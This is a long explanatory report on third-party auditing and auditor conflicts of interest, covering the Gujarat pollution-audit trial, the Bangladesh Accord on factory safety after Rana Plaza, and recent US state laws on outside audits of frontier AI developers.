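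The Nike data fit his argument, since suppliers scored higher in countries with stronger laws. But those countries are often richer too, so the law may not be the cause. Weil and Mallo (2007), a US study that Hiscox and colleagues review, gives more direct evidence that private monitoring works better when backed by government enforcement. The US Department of Labor could block shipments from garment contractors that broke wage laws, and clothing manufacturers agreed to monitor their contractors to avoid losing shipments. Weil and Mallo surveyed samples of about 70 contractors in California and New York. Monitored contractors complied with the minimum wage substantially more often than unmonitored ones in every survey except New York's in 2001. The monitors had a reason to find violations, because the manufacturers could lose their goods if the government found the violations first.

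The auditing industry partly agrees with Bartley. After the Karachi fire, RINA wrote that a certifier can't verify what a factory does day to day and that its assessment is "no substitute" for enforcing local safety law. In 2025, after a report of abuses in Pakistani textile factories, Social Accountability International's *SAI disclosure re use of certification scheme at factory* described certificates as one part of a buyer's checks, not a replacement for them. SAI also defends SA8000 as the scheme best equipped to limit cheating and corruption in the industry.

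Many auditors and consultants blame the brands, which demand lower prices and faster delivery while forbidding the long hours needed to meet the deadlines. Mark Anner, a labor researcher at Pennsylvania State University, surveyed and interviewed hundreds of workers and managers in Vietnam, Bangladesh and India. He also found that buyers' pressure on prices and deadlines contributed directly to low wages and forced overtime. He wants to replace audits with binding agreements between brands and unions that workers can enforce.

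## The Gujarat experiment on who chooses and pays auditors

Most of the evidence on auditor capture in forests and factories is observational. Isman inferred from audit reports which forest certifiers were lenient, and Short and colleagues found that factory audits listed fewer violations when the supplier paid. In both studies, people had reasons for choosing the auditor or the payment arrangement, and those reasons could have affected the results. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers randomly chose which industrial plants would keep choosing and paying their own auditors. These auditors measured pollution, but they had the same conflict of interest as forest and factory auditors.

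### Audits that cost less than the measurements

In 1995 farmers sued the Gujarat government for failing to stop the dumping of industrial waste into an irrigation canal, according to 3ie's *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019). (3ie, a grant-making organization, helped fund the trial.) In response, the state's High Court required the plants most likely to pollute to get an outside audit every year. These audits supplemented inspections by the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board, which was responsible for about 20,000 plants.

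Each plant hired and paid a private audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and the regulator. As safeguards, the rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row and let the regulator ban auditors who filed false reports.

These safeguards did not work well. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use. Manufacturers then asked the High Court to abolish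 the audits because nobody acted on them. In 2010 the court refused and ordered the regulator to make sure the data "does not collect dust in the archives of the office", according to a Harvard Kennedy School teaching case (2016).

Duflo and colleagues checked the reports by sending engineers from independent colleges to repeat the measurements. The legal limit for particulate matter, the dust and soot in chimney gases, was 150 milligrams per cubic meter. Auditors reported that 73% of plants had readings between 75% and 100% of the limit and that 7% exceeded it. The engineers found 19% of plants in that range and 59% above the limit.

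If plants had really kept their pollution just below the limit to save money, the engineers' readings would have clustered there too. Plants knew their audit dates in advance and the engineers came unannounced, so plants might have run their filters only on audit days. This can't explain most of the gap between the two sets of readings, because plants under the reformed system also knew their audit dates and the gap there was much smaller.

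The engineers also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Those plants would have passed with accurate readings, so their auditors had probably written down an unremarkable passing figure to save the cost of measuring, not to protect a polluter.

Across all pollutants, 56% of the engineers' readings were within the limit, and the share in the auditors' reports was 29 percentage points higher. The engineers mainly visited plants whose auditors also worked under the reformed system, so these exact figures may not apply to every plant under the old system.

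### What the researchers changed

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities, for two years from 2009. The lottery moved 233 of them to a reformed system and left the other 240 in the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
- They paid auditors 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, whatever the report contained. The fee covered the cost of measuring and a small profit.
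- Engineers back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit. Auditors knew the odds but not which readings the engineers would check.
- In the second year only, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

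### Fewer false passes and less pollution

The reform reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%, from 29% of readings to about 5%. Under the reform, auditors still reported 39% of the plants as just below the limit for particulate matter, while the back-checks found 14% there.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The share of readings that the same firm reported as compliant was 18 percentage points lower at plants in the reformed system than at plants in the old one. The improvement therefore didn't depend on replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Stricter licensing of auditors might also have achieved little, since a firm that reported accurately at one plant could be filing false readings at another.

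About six months after the last audit visits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and air pollution did not change significantly. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

Pollution could fall without more plants complying because many plants were far above the limit. The limit for biochemical oxygen demand, a measure of organic waste in water, is 30 milligrams per liter. At plants whose wastewater received no further treatment elsewhere, back-checks found an average of 191, with a standard deviation of 203. A drop of 0.21 standard deviations, or about 43 milligrams per liter, would still leave an average plant at about five times the limit.

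The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the regulator punished large violations severely far more often than small ones. It issued a closure warning or cut off utilities in less than 10% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit by less than half, but in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded a limit more than tenfold. The worst polluters therefore had much more to fear from an accurate report than plants slightly above the limit did.

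The size of the reduction is less certain than the improvement in reporting. A few plants in the old system had extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings lowers the estimate from 0.21 to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues argue against capping them because other samples from the same plants were also far above average. They tentatively put the benefits of the reform at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300.

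### Which changes can be separated

Each plant got either the old system or the whole package of changes, so the trial can't show how much each change contributed. In particular, it can't separate the effect of who chooses the auditor from the effect of who pays. The researchers had too few plants to test each change alone.

They also expected some of the changes to fail if made alone. If auditors earned more but nobody checked their work, they could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. Back-checks would do less if plants still chose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would still bring in clients. Random assignment would not help much if the fee was too low to pay for the measurements. These arguments are plausible, but the trial did not test them.

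The bonuses began a year after the other reforms, which provides some separate evidence of their effect. Auditors' readings under the reformed system fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when the bonuses started. Readings in the old system stayed roughly flat. Plants are unlikely to have become dirtier at that moment, so the auditors probably became more honest. But the researchers did not assign the bonuses by lottery, so something else that changed between the two years may have contributed to the jump. For example, they reassigned auditors to plants at the start of each year.

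The evidence about back-checks alone is weaker. Near the end of the trial, the engineers began visiting plants in the old system too. Audit firms with a recently back-checked client then reported more accurately at other plants in that system. This suggests the risk of a back-check can improve reporting even when the plant still chooses and pays the auditor.

### The arithmetic of a back-check

Suppose that a false pass is worth 10 to an auditor, in saved costs and future business, and that being caught costs 100. Honesty pays when

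chance of being caught × 100 > 10

so the chance has to exceed 10%. If engineers back-check 20% of audits and recognize every false pass, a dishonest auditor expects to lose 20 in order to gain 10. A regulator can therefore keep auditors honest without repeating most of their work, as long as the penalty is large. If being caught costs only 50, the chance has to exceed 20%.

Pollution is relatively easy to back-check. The engineers used the same methods as the auditors, at the same points in the plant and usually within a couple of weeks of the audit. But pollution varies from day to day, so one mismatch proves little. The researchers combined the differences for nine pollutants into a single score before they ranked the auditors.

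Back-checks are harder to use when quality is a matter of judgment, because two honest inspectors may disagree about, for example, whether a factory's workers are free to form a union. Suppose a back-check flags 60% of false passes but also 20% of honest reports. If inspectors back-check 20% of audits, a dishonest auditor has a 12% chance of being flagged, which is above the 10% threshold. But an honest auditor has a 4% chance, so cheating adds only 8 percentage points. Cheating is still profitable, because the auditor gains 10 and expects to lose only an extra 8.

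To reverse this, inspectors would have to back-check more than a quarter of audits or the penalty would have to exceed 125. A larger penalty would also fall on more honest auditors by mistake, and some of them might leave the business.

A back-check also can't expose false wage records that deceive both the first auditor and the back-checker. In that case, a bonus for matching the back-check would reward the first auditor for missing the fraud.

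### The regulator behind the audits

Audits in Gujarat were compulsory, unlike forest certification, but about 30% of the plants in the trial still submitted no report in a given year. The rate was similar under both systems. Some plants claimed that the rules did not apply to them, and others risked the penalty. Duflo and colleagues suspect that especially dirty plants were among those that did not report.

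The regulator also enforced its penalties. In the year before the trial, it had cut off utilities to about 10% of the plants at least once. The reduction in pollution probably depended on this record, because a plant has little reason to spend money on cutting pollution if nobody acts on an accurate report.

The same researchers ran a second trial with the regulator at the same time, to test whether more government inspections would reduce pollution. They doubled the inspection rate for some plants and required the regulator to assign the extra inspections at random (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018, *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*). Compliance rose only slightly. The extra inspections produced more citations, but the regulator was no more likely to find extreme polluters, according to the 2014 working paper by Duflo and colleagues.

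The regulator normally chose which plants to inspect. Half received less than one inspection a year, while those it expected to be dirtiest might receive ten. In simulations, Duflo and colleagues estimated that inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. Random inspections ignore what the regulator already knows, so randomness is less useful here than in assigning auditors, where it stops plants from choosing lenient ones. But the regulator's information about pollution was poor, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. More accurate audits could help provide that monitoring.

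### What happened to the reform

The regulator's leadership approved random assignment, fixed fees and back-checks in 2012. Hardik Shah, a senior official at the regulator and one of the study's investigators, helped persuade his colleagues. The High Court had created the audits and had to approve any changes, so the reform did not begin until January 2015.

Even then, the regulator introduced only random assignment and fixed fees. In 2019 its officials were still reviewing audit reports themselves, without sending anyone to repeat the measurements. No official gave 3ie a reason, but 3ie suggests that a lack of staff or money, or the influence of existing auditors, may be why. The 80% reduction in false passes came from a package that included back-checks, so it does not reliably estimate the partial reform's effect.

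National policymakers praised the reform, but other states were slow to copy it. Regulators in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh considered versions of it but adopted none. Unlike Gujarat, those states had no system of outside audits to build on, and their plants continued to certify their own compliance.

In August 2025 India's Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued rules for a national system of environmental auditors. One rule requires random assignment of auditors, but another allows auditors to carry out audits assigned by a plant's owner, and it is unclear how the two fit together. The rules bar auditors from having other financial ties to the companies they audit, but leave the amount and method of payment to later guidelines. A new agency must monitor auditors' performance, but the rule assigning this duty does not specify back-checks.

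The government intends the auditors to make up for a shortage of inspectors. State pollution regulators had 5,671 vacancies among 11,562 approved posts, according to Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025). A former head of Bihar's regulator told the outlet that the authorities would still have to act on any violations the auditors found. The regulators had unclear powers to punish and often depended on other authorities to close a plant.

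The National Productivity Council, an autonomous body under the commerce ministry, agreed to run the system, as The Week's *National Productivity Council to act as designated agency for environment audit* (2026) reported in March. The council will examine, register and monitor the auditors. On May 26, 2026, it announced that application forms for auditors would be available soon.

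## The Bangladesh Accord after the Rana Plaza collapse

In Gujarat, a court and a regulator took the choice of auditor away from industrial plants. Foreign clothing brands made a similar change in Bangladesh by private contract after the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed on April 24, 2013. According to Human Rights Watch (2018), the collapse killed 1,135 workers and injured more than 2,000. Other counts differ by a few deaths.

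### Why the audits missed the building

Five garment factories occupied the eight-story building. It had a permit for commercial use, but its owner had illegally altered it to hold factories. Cracks appeared the day before the collapse, and an engineer called the building unsafe. A bank on a lower floor kept its staff away, but factory managers ordered their workers back inside.

Auditors had visited some of these factories. A few months before the collapse, the German company TÜV Rheinland audited one of them, Phantom Apparel, under the procedures of the Business Social Compliance Initiative (BSCI), an association of retailers and brands. TÜV said afterward that this system did not cover fire or building safety. Bureau Veritas had done audits for the Canadian retailer Loblaw. According to BTW Media's summary of Canadian court records, Loblaw had not expressly commissioned Bureau Veritas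 to assess the structure, and the auditors were not structural engineers. The courts dismissed the claims over the collapse.

These audits checked factories against a code of conduct, so a completely honest auditor could have passed every factory in Rana Plaza without learning anything about the building's columns. Making auditors more independent reduces leniency but doesn't help them find hazards that nobody has asked them to look for.

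However, TÜV Rheinland's report described the building's construction quality as good, according to *More for show than safety* by ECCHR, a Berlin legal group that supported a complaint over the audit. ECCHR also argues that the auditors missed child labor and forced overtime, which were within their task.

### A contract that unions could enforce

In May 2013, brands and unions signed a five-year contract, the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. According to the International Accord's *Bangladesh Safety Agreement*, the first signatories were 40 brands and retailers, two global union federations and eight Bangladeshi unions. By July 2015, 220 companies had signed.

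A steering committee with equal numbers of company and union seats ran the program, and the International Labour Organization, a UN agency, supplied a neutral chair. The committee hired a chief safety inspector, whose engineers examined each factory's structure, wiring and fire protection. The brands paid for the program, so the factory neither chose nor paid its inspector. The Accord published each inspection report with a repair plan.

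The contract bound the brands but not the factories, which had not signed it. The brands had to make their suppliers accept inspections and carry out repairs on schedule, and had to negotiate prices and other terms that made the repairs affordable. If a factory still refused to make repairs after being warned, every signatory had to stop buying from it.

A union that thought a brand had broken these promises could complain to the committee and, if dissatisfied with the result, go to binding arbitration. It could then ask a court in the brand's home country to enforce the award. But a code of conduct gives workers no claim against a brand that ignores its own auditors.

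Several American retailers refused to sign the Accord because of the unions' role and the arbitration clause, according to *Multinational enforcement of labor law* (Boudreau, 2023). They instead formed the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, whose 29 members included Walmart, Gap and Target.

| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Parties | Brands and unions | Brands only |
| Control | Companies and unions have equal seats | Company-led |
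| If a brand breaks its promises | Unions can take it to binding arbitration | Unions have no contract to enforce |
| Cost of repairs | Brands must agree terms that make repairs affordable | Weaker commitments on financing |
| If a factory refuses repairs | All signatories stop buying | All members stop buying |
| First term | Five years from 2013, then renewed | Five years from 2013, then closed |

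The two schemes treated factories much alike. They differed mainly in what anyone could do about a brand that failed to keep its word.

### What the factories repaired

By the end of the Accord's first term in May 2018, factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards that engineers found in the first inspections, by the Accord's own count. The Alliance, which covered 600 to 700 factories with 1.21 million workers, reported 93% when it closed that December. Both percentages weight all hazards equally, so a blocked aisle counts as much as a weak column. A factory that has fixed 17 of 20 hazards scores 85% even if the other three are a missing alarm, a missing fire door and an overloaded floor. Factories tended to leave expensive repairs like these until last.

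Repairs depended on repeated visits. The RMG Sustainability Council (RSC) took over the Accord's work in Bangladesh in 2020. Its *Monthly Report November 2025* (2026) lists 71,042 inspections since 2014, of which 8,675 were initial ones, so engineers made about seven later visits for every first one. Textile Insights, a trade magazine, reports 140,000 corrected problems at 2,400 factories over ten years, or nearly 60 per factory.

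The Alliance suspended 179 factories over its life, and the Accord had cut off more than 100 by 2019. These numbers are large enough to make the threat of exclusion credible, but some excluded factories may have kept supplying buyers outside both schemes.

Unions took only two cases to an arbitration tribunal. In 2016 the global union federations IndustriALL and UNI accused two unnamed brands of failing to make suppliers repair their factories on time and failing to help make the repairs affordable. The Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague administered the cases, and both ended in settlements. One brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at its suppliers' factories. The promise to help make repairs affordable was the contract's most unusual term, but no tribunal ever decided how much it required a brand to contribute.

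The repair figures come from the schemes' own engineers. They are better evidence than a report from an auditor hired by the factory, but nobody published independent back-checks on the scale of those in Gujarat. Deaths don't provide a clear test either, because Bangladesh had no factory collapse on the scale of Rana Plaza before 2013 and has had none since.

### A randomized trial of safety committees

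Laura Boudreau, an economist at Columbia University, used a lottery to test one part of the Alliance's program. After Rana Plaza, Bangladesh required factories with 50 or more workers to have a safety committee with equal numbers of workers and managers. Factory owners resisted because they saw the committees as a step toward collective bargaining. The government took more than two years to publish the detailed rules and then enforced them weakly.

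The Alliance decided to enforce the law itself, and it introduced the program in stages. Boudreau randomly assigned 41 of 84 factories to go first and the other 43 to wait. In the first group, the Alliance briefly trained committee members, approved a plan of action and monitored it for six months. Her team visited every factory three times over nearly a year, and an assessor used a checklist to inspect the production floor on the last two visits.

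Boudreau's *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law*, in the version that *Econometrica* accepted, reports that compliance with the committee law rose by 0.22 standard deviations. An index of physical safety and safety awareness rose by 0.16. If factories' scores follow a bell curve, the gain on the safety index would move an average factory from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. At the 62 factories with usable clinic records, the share of workers seeking medical care fell by 15 to 16%. Minor injuries in the official registers rose slightly, probably because workers became more willing to report them.

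The trial found no loss of wages, jobs or productivity. But the safety gains came almost entirely from factories that were already well managed. Badly managed factories did not improve, and their workers became less satisfied with their jobs in the first few months. By the third visit, compliance with the law was still higher in the first group, but the difference in safety was no longer statistically significant.

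Selection can't explain these differences because a lottery assigned factories to the two groups, but the trial tested something narrower than the paper's title suggests. Both groups already belonged to the Alliance and faced its building inspections and threat of suspension, so the trial measured the effect of enforcing one more rule, not the effect of the Alliance. To enter the trial, factories also needed a properly chosen body of worker representatives, which probably excluded some of the worst factories. The Alliance helped pay for the research but had no right to review or block the paper.

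### Wages and working conditions across the industry

Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2023), in *The effects of international scrutiny on manufacturing workers*, studied the whole industry using six rounds of Bangladesh's Labor Force Survey. They used triple difference, an extension of difference-in-differences. They compared the change for garment workers with the change for other workers, then compared that difference in the main exporting districts with the same difference in the rest of the country.

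Suppose, with invented numbers, that garment wages in the exporting districts rose by 25% and other wages there by 12%. In the rest of the country they rose by 8% and 5%. The estimated effect is

(25 − 12) − (8 − 5) = 10 percentage points

The second bracket removes anything that raised garment wages everywhere.

Working conditions improved by an estimated 0.80 standard deviations, enough to move an average worker's job from the 50th percentile to about the 79th. Wages rose by about 10%. The results come from a survey of workers, so neither factories nor inspectors could edit them.

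*Does international scrutiny improve workplace safety in the manufacturing sector?* (Nagashima, 2024) lists the components of the conditions index, which include sick leave, maternity leave, written contracts, harassment and work injuries. Neither the Accord nor the Alliance dealt mainly with these, and the index does not measure whether a building is sound. The estimate also combines the effects of the Accord and the Alliance with those of everything else that followed the collapse, including a rise in the lowest monthly minimum wage for garment workers from 3,000 to 5,300 taka, which could account for much of the gain in wages.

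The wage result also depends on the comparison group. An earlier draft, *The Effects of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers* (Bossavie, Cho and Heath, 2020), compared garment workers with workers in a weighted mix of other industries. It found that women's wages rose at first but by 2016 were about 20% lower than they would otherwise have been. Working conditions improved in both versions, by 0.45 standard deviations in the draft. The published estimate supersedes the draft, but it deserves less confidence because the direction of the result changed with the method.

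### Contract, disaster, buyers or unions

Campaigners had proposed a binding agreement two years before the collapse. Gap negotiated over it in 2011 but announced in October 2012 that it would rely on its own monitoring, according to the Clean Clothes Campaign. The American company PVH and the German retailer Tchibo signed an early version, but it never got the four signatories it needed to take effect. No other brand signed after a fire at the Tazreen factory killed at least 112 workers in November 2012, but dozens signed the Accord within weeks of the Rana Plaza collapse. Without the collapse, the Accord probably would not have started in 2013.

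A disaster alone isn't enough. The Accord did not reach Pakistan until 2023, more than ten years after the Ali Enterprises fire. Bangladesh was the world's second-largest clothing exporter, so many more brands had their reputations at risk there.

Buyers acting together probably did the most to make factories carry out repairs. Suppose a factory earns $100,000 a year from each of five buyers and needs $300,000 of repairs. If one buyer threatens to leave, the owner may prefer to lose $100,000 a year and look for a replacement. If all five threaten to leave, the owner would lose $500,000 a year and so will make the repairs. Competitors that supply the same brands also have to spend money on repairs, so a factory that improves first is at less of a disadvantage.

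Some evidence from outside Bangladesh also supports the importance of buyer power. Amengual and Distelhorst (2019), in a study of Gap's suppliers that Boudreau summarizes, found that a failing audit grade improved compliance when it came with a threat to reduce orders. The Alliance's repair rate is also evidence for buyer power, because the Alliance achieved it without union signatories or arbitration by unions. But the Alliance did not operate in isolation from the Accord, since some factories supplied members of both schemes and American brands that had rejected the Accord were under pressure to show equally good results.

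The contract and the unions may have mattered more for keeping brands committed once public attention faded. Clean Clothes Campaign's *The Accord on Safety* credits the Accord's success to its penalties and to the unions' half of the governing seats. The campaign helped create the Accord and so has an interest in this view, but the two schemes' later histories offer some support for it. The Alliance closed on schedule, and 22 of its 29 members joined a successor, Nirapon. Brands and unions have renewed the Accord three times. But renewal was voluntary, and the companies that chose the stricter scheme in 2013 may have been more committed from the start.

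Union participation also meant that some signatories had a reason to use the arbitration clause. Brands have little reason to take each other to arbitration over a supplier's missing fire doors, and the unions brought both cases. No study separates the effects of these four factors, and none is likely to, because there are only two schemes to compare, both in one country.

### Factories outside the scheme and the cost of repairs

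The Accord and the Alliance together covered 60 to 70% of the garment sector, and the government was responsible for the rest. The factories outside the two programs may well have been more dangerous. Large factories often pass work to small subcontractors in buildings not designed for industry. Labowitz and Baumann-Pauly (2015), cited in Bossavie and colleagues' draft, estimated that 54% of Bangladesh's garment factories were unregistered, indirect suppliers.

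In October 2025 a fire at a garment factory and chemical warehouse in Mirpur, a district of Dhaka, killed at least 16 people behind locked exits. To the Accord's knowledge, no signatory had listed the factory, so the Accord's engineers had no role there. A scheme that works through brands can't reach factories that don't supply those brands, or that supply them without their knowledge.

Brands became more reluctant to buy from factories that subcontracted. This may have moved some work into safer buildings, but it may also have left some small factories with less money for repairs. The Labor Force Survey includes workers in both inspected and uninspected factories, so the improvement in average conditions is some evidence that the reforms did not simply push bad conditions elsewhere.

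Even inspected factories could have hazards outside the program's scope. A boiler exploded at the Multifabs factory in 2017, when the Accord did not yet inspect boilers. The Accord began a pilot program for them afterward, according to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Failing workers by design*, and the RSC now inspects boilers. TÜV Rheinland had also audited Multifabs, but its report omitted the hazards that the Accord had already published.

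Suppliers paid for most of the repairs, despite the brands' promise to make them affordable. Bossavie and colleagues report in a draft that buyers were pressing for lower prices at the same time. Some factories raised workers' production targets to recover the cost, and others closed. Garrett Brown, a workplace safety specialist, had warned in Common Dreams (2013) that no agreement could overcome the prevailing business model of global supply chains. The repairs suggest he was too pessimistic about building safety, but the pressure on prices supports his concern about the business model.

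### Union rights and the successor agreements

The Accord gave unions power over brands but did not give workers much more power over their employers in Bangladesh. In 2013 a US Senate committee described collective bargaining in the country's garment sector as "virtually nonexistent". The Alliance checked whether factories' worker representatives had been democratically chosen, and often had to arrange new elections. In most Alliance factories, no union had the right to choose the safety representatives, so a joint committee of workers and managers chose them.

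Workers can report dangers through the Accord's complaints system, which had received more than 4,000 safety and health complaints by late 2025. It also received many complaints about matters it couldn't handle, such as unpaid wages. Brands and unions agreed to extend the system to cover these matters and basic labor rights, including the right to organize. The extension was due to begin in November 2025 with more than 50 brands and 1,000 factories, but by February 2026 it was on hold pending a slower introduction.

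Wages and dismissals remain in dispute. IANS's *Concerns raised over unpaid wages, mass layoffs, unsafe working conditions* (2026) reports that a human rights group found widespread labor violations in the first half of the year. Lawler's *Fashion brands urged to back Bangladesh workers* (2026) reports that, after protests over the minimum wage, campaigners asked brands to support the workers. The safety agreement does not oblige brands to pay for a higher minimum wage.

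The Accord has become an international framework with separate agreements for Bangladesh and Pakistan. Since 2020 the RSC has run the Bangladeshi program, and factory owners now share control of it with brands and unions. This gives the owners more reason to cooperate, but also a say in the inspections of their own factories. Brands still fund the work. The International Accord's *Information Pack for Brands and Retailers* (2026) sets each brand's yearly contribution to the international secretariat at $250 to $100,000, depending on factors such as how much it buys. The country programs charge their own fees.

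In September 2026 the International Accord announced its 300th signatory, the most for any version of the agreement. The signatories buy from over 2,000 factories with 3.4 million workers in Bangladesh and Pakistan. According to IndustriALL, four brands that buy from Pakistan, including Hugo Boss and LPP, do not intend to sign the renewed Pakistan agreement.

On the thirteenth anniversary of the collapse, in April 2026, the Accord acknowledged that hundreds of factories had not fully fixed the hazards that engineers had found. At the time, brands and unions were preparing to negotiate extending the Bangladesh agreement beyond December 31, 2026. In September, a gas explosion and fire at Pretty Composite Textiles in Ashulia, outside Dhaka, killed at least nine people. The International Accord's *Statement on Ashulia Factory Explosion and Fire* gives the preliminary explanation that a spark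 from a power line near the edge of the site may have ignited the gas.

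## Laws and bills on third-party auditing of frontier AI

Brands and unions set up the Bangladesh Accord by private contract, but American legislators have begun to pass laws on auditing frontier AI. In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require yearly outside audits of large frontier developers. California followed in September with rules for AI auditors, but its new laws don't require developers to hire one. A bill in Congress would go further than either state by licensing some auditors and having them judge whether a developer's safety measures are good enough.

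### A market for private regulators

Much of this legislation draws on a proposal to have private bodies do most of the regulating. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, applied the idea to AI in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2019). In their model, the government sets the outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars. It licenses private regulators, which develop their own methods of achieving that outcome and compete for clients. Companies must hire a licensed regulator but can choose which one.

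Governments struggle to recruit AI experts, and laws about AI go out of date quickly. A private regulator could change its tests without waiting for a legislature, and competition should reward regulators that find better or cheaper methods. Competition could also reward leniency, as it seems to among forest certifiers, so this approach relies on the government to measure outcomes and take away licenses. A government can count car accidents, but it has much less to measure when the aim is to prevent a catastrophe that has never happened.

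Dean Ball, a technology policy analyst, proposed voluntary certification in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Developers could seek certification from a government-authorized private body. Certified developers would gain some protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their AI models.

Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI, sponsored SB 813, a California bill with a similar bargain. Under the 2025 version, one of several preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the state's attorney general would have designated private certifiers for renewable three-year terms. Each applicant would have submitted a plan for reducing risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and AI models acting outside human control. Once designated, a certifier could have certified AI models and withdrawn certificates from those that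 stopped meeting its requirements.

In return, developers would have received a "rebuttable presumption" of reasonable care. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, a court would have assumed that the developer had been careful unless the person suing proved otherwise. People who sue for negligence usually have to prove carelessness anyway, so developers would have benefited mainly from having the certificate itself count as evidence of care.

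This protection can encourage certifier shopping. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer faces a possible $500 million judgment and that certification lowers its chance of losing from 20% to 12%. The certificate is then worth $40 million (8% of $500 million). If a strict certifier demands $30 million of safety work and a lenient one demands $5 million, the developer nets $10 million with the strict certifier and $35 million with the lenient one. The strict certifier is the better choice only if the lenient one risks losing its designation.

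Legislators later removed the presumption from SB 813 and renamed the private bodies independent verification organizations (IVOs).

### Illinois requires a yearly audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on July 6, 2026. California and New York already required large developers to disclose safety information, but *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the Illinois law's annual audit as a significant step beyond both states' laws. An earlier version of California's 2025 frontier AI law also included an annual audit, according to *SB 813* (2026), a hearing analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

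Illinois's SB 315, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires the audit for companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had over $500 million in revenue the previous year. From 2028, each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", a document explaining how it manages catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk that a model will help cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover ten topics, including how the company decides which capabilities are dangerous and how it protects its models from theft, but the company sets the actual limits.

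The audit requirement starts in 2028. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* points out that this gives the field about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise.

Auditors must report whether the company has substantially complied with the law, which includes following its own framework. They do not have to judge whether the framework is adequate. If a company promises to test each model for two days before release and does so, it passes, even if a proper test would take two months. Similarly, nobody had asked the auditors at Rana Plaza to assess the building's structure.

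But the audit covers more than paperwork, because the auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for safety have enough authority. The company must provide all reasonably necessary materials, unredacted, but it can make auditors read them on its premises and forbid them to take notes.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result. These rules prevent a developer from openly buying a favorable report, but it can still replace a strict auditor the following year. Auditors need "demonstrated competence", including experience with specialists in frontier AI safety. No agency licenses them or repeats a sample of their audits.

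The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. It can remove passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, if it describes and justifies the redactions. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy. The law gives them no right to the full report, so they may have trouble telling whether a redaction hides a trade secret or a safety failure.

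A bad audit report brings no automatic penalty. The attorney general can sue a developer for breaking its own framework or skipping the audit, and a court can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2% of that revenue. The law doesn't allow private citizens to sue or the state to block a model's release. Developers may therefore worry more about a published report of serious failures than about the fine.

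### California's auditor rules and Virginia's study

SB 813 changed again in the summer of 2026. The June version would have created a seven-member commission to write two levels of safety standards, one for legal compliance and a stricter one for companies that wanted to go further. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), omits both the commission and the two levels. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9, along with a companion bill, AB 1405.

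SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to write the criteria for designating IVOs. Applicants will have to describe their qualifications and methods and show that they can manage conflicts of interest. An IVO can accept payment at "reasonable market rates" from the company it assesses, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The agency must also write procedures for suspending or removing IVOs for reasons such as conflicts of interest, false statements or weak cybersecurity.

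Hiring an IVO is voluntary, and developers have less reason to do it than under the 2025 version. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI system, a court can consider an audit that followed a recognized standard, but the audit doesn't settle the case or create a presumption of care. Each IVO must report yearly to the agency and the Legislature on its methods and any relevant funding changes, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish the IVO's assessments.

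The final law keeps only part of Hadfield's model. California will approve private assessors, but it will not require companies to hire them or set an outcome for the assessors to achieve.

AB 1405 regulates a broader group of auditors. The final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires the same agency to open a public registry by January 1, 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls an AI system needs to comply with state law.

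Registered auditors can't audit their own work or assign to an audit anyone who held a relevant job at the audited company in the previous 12 months. An earlier version of the law would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after the audit. The final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit, so they can apply as soon as it ends.

The auditor gives its report to the company, and AB 1405 doesn't require publication. The report must list any relevant matters that the auditor didn't assess and any important gaps in its access. If the company chose to share the report, this list would help readers interpret a finding of no problems.

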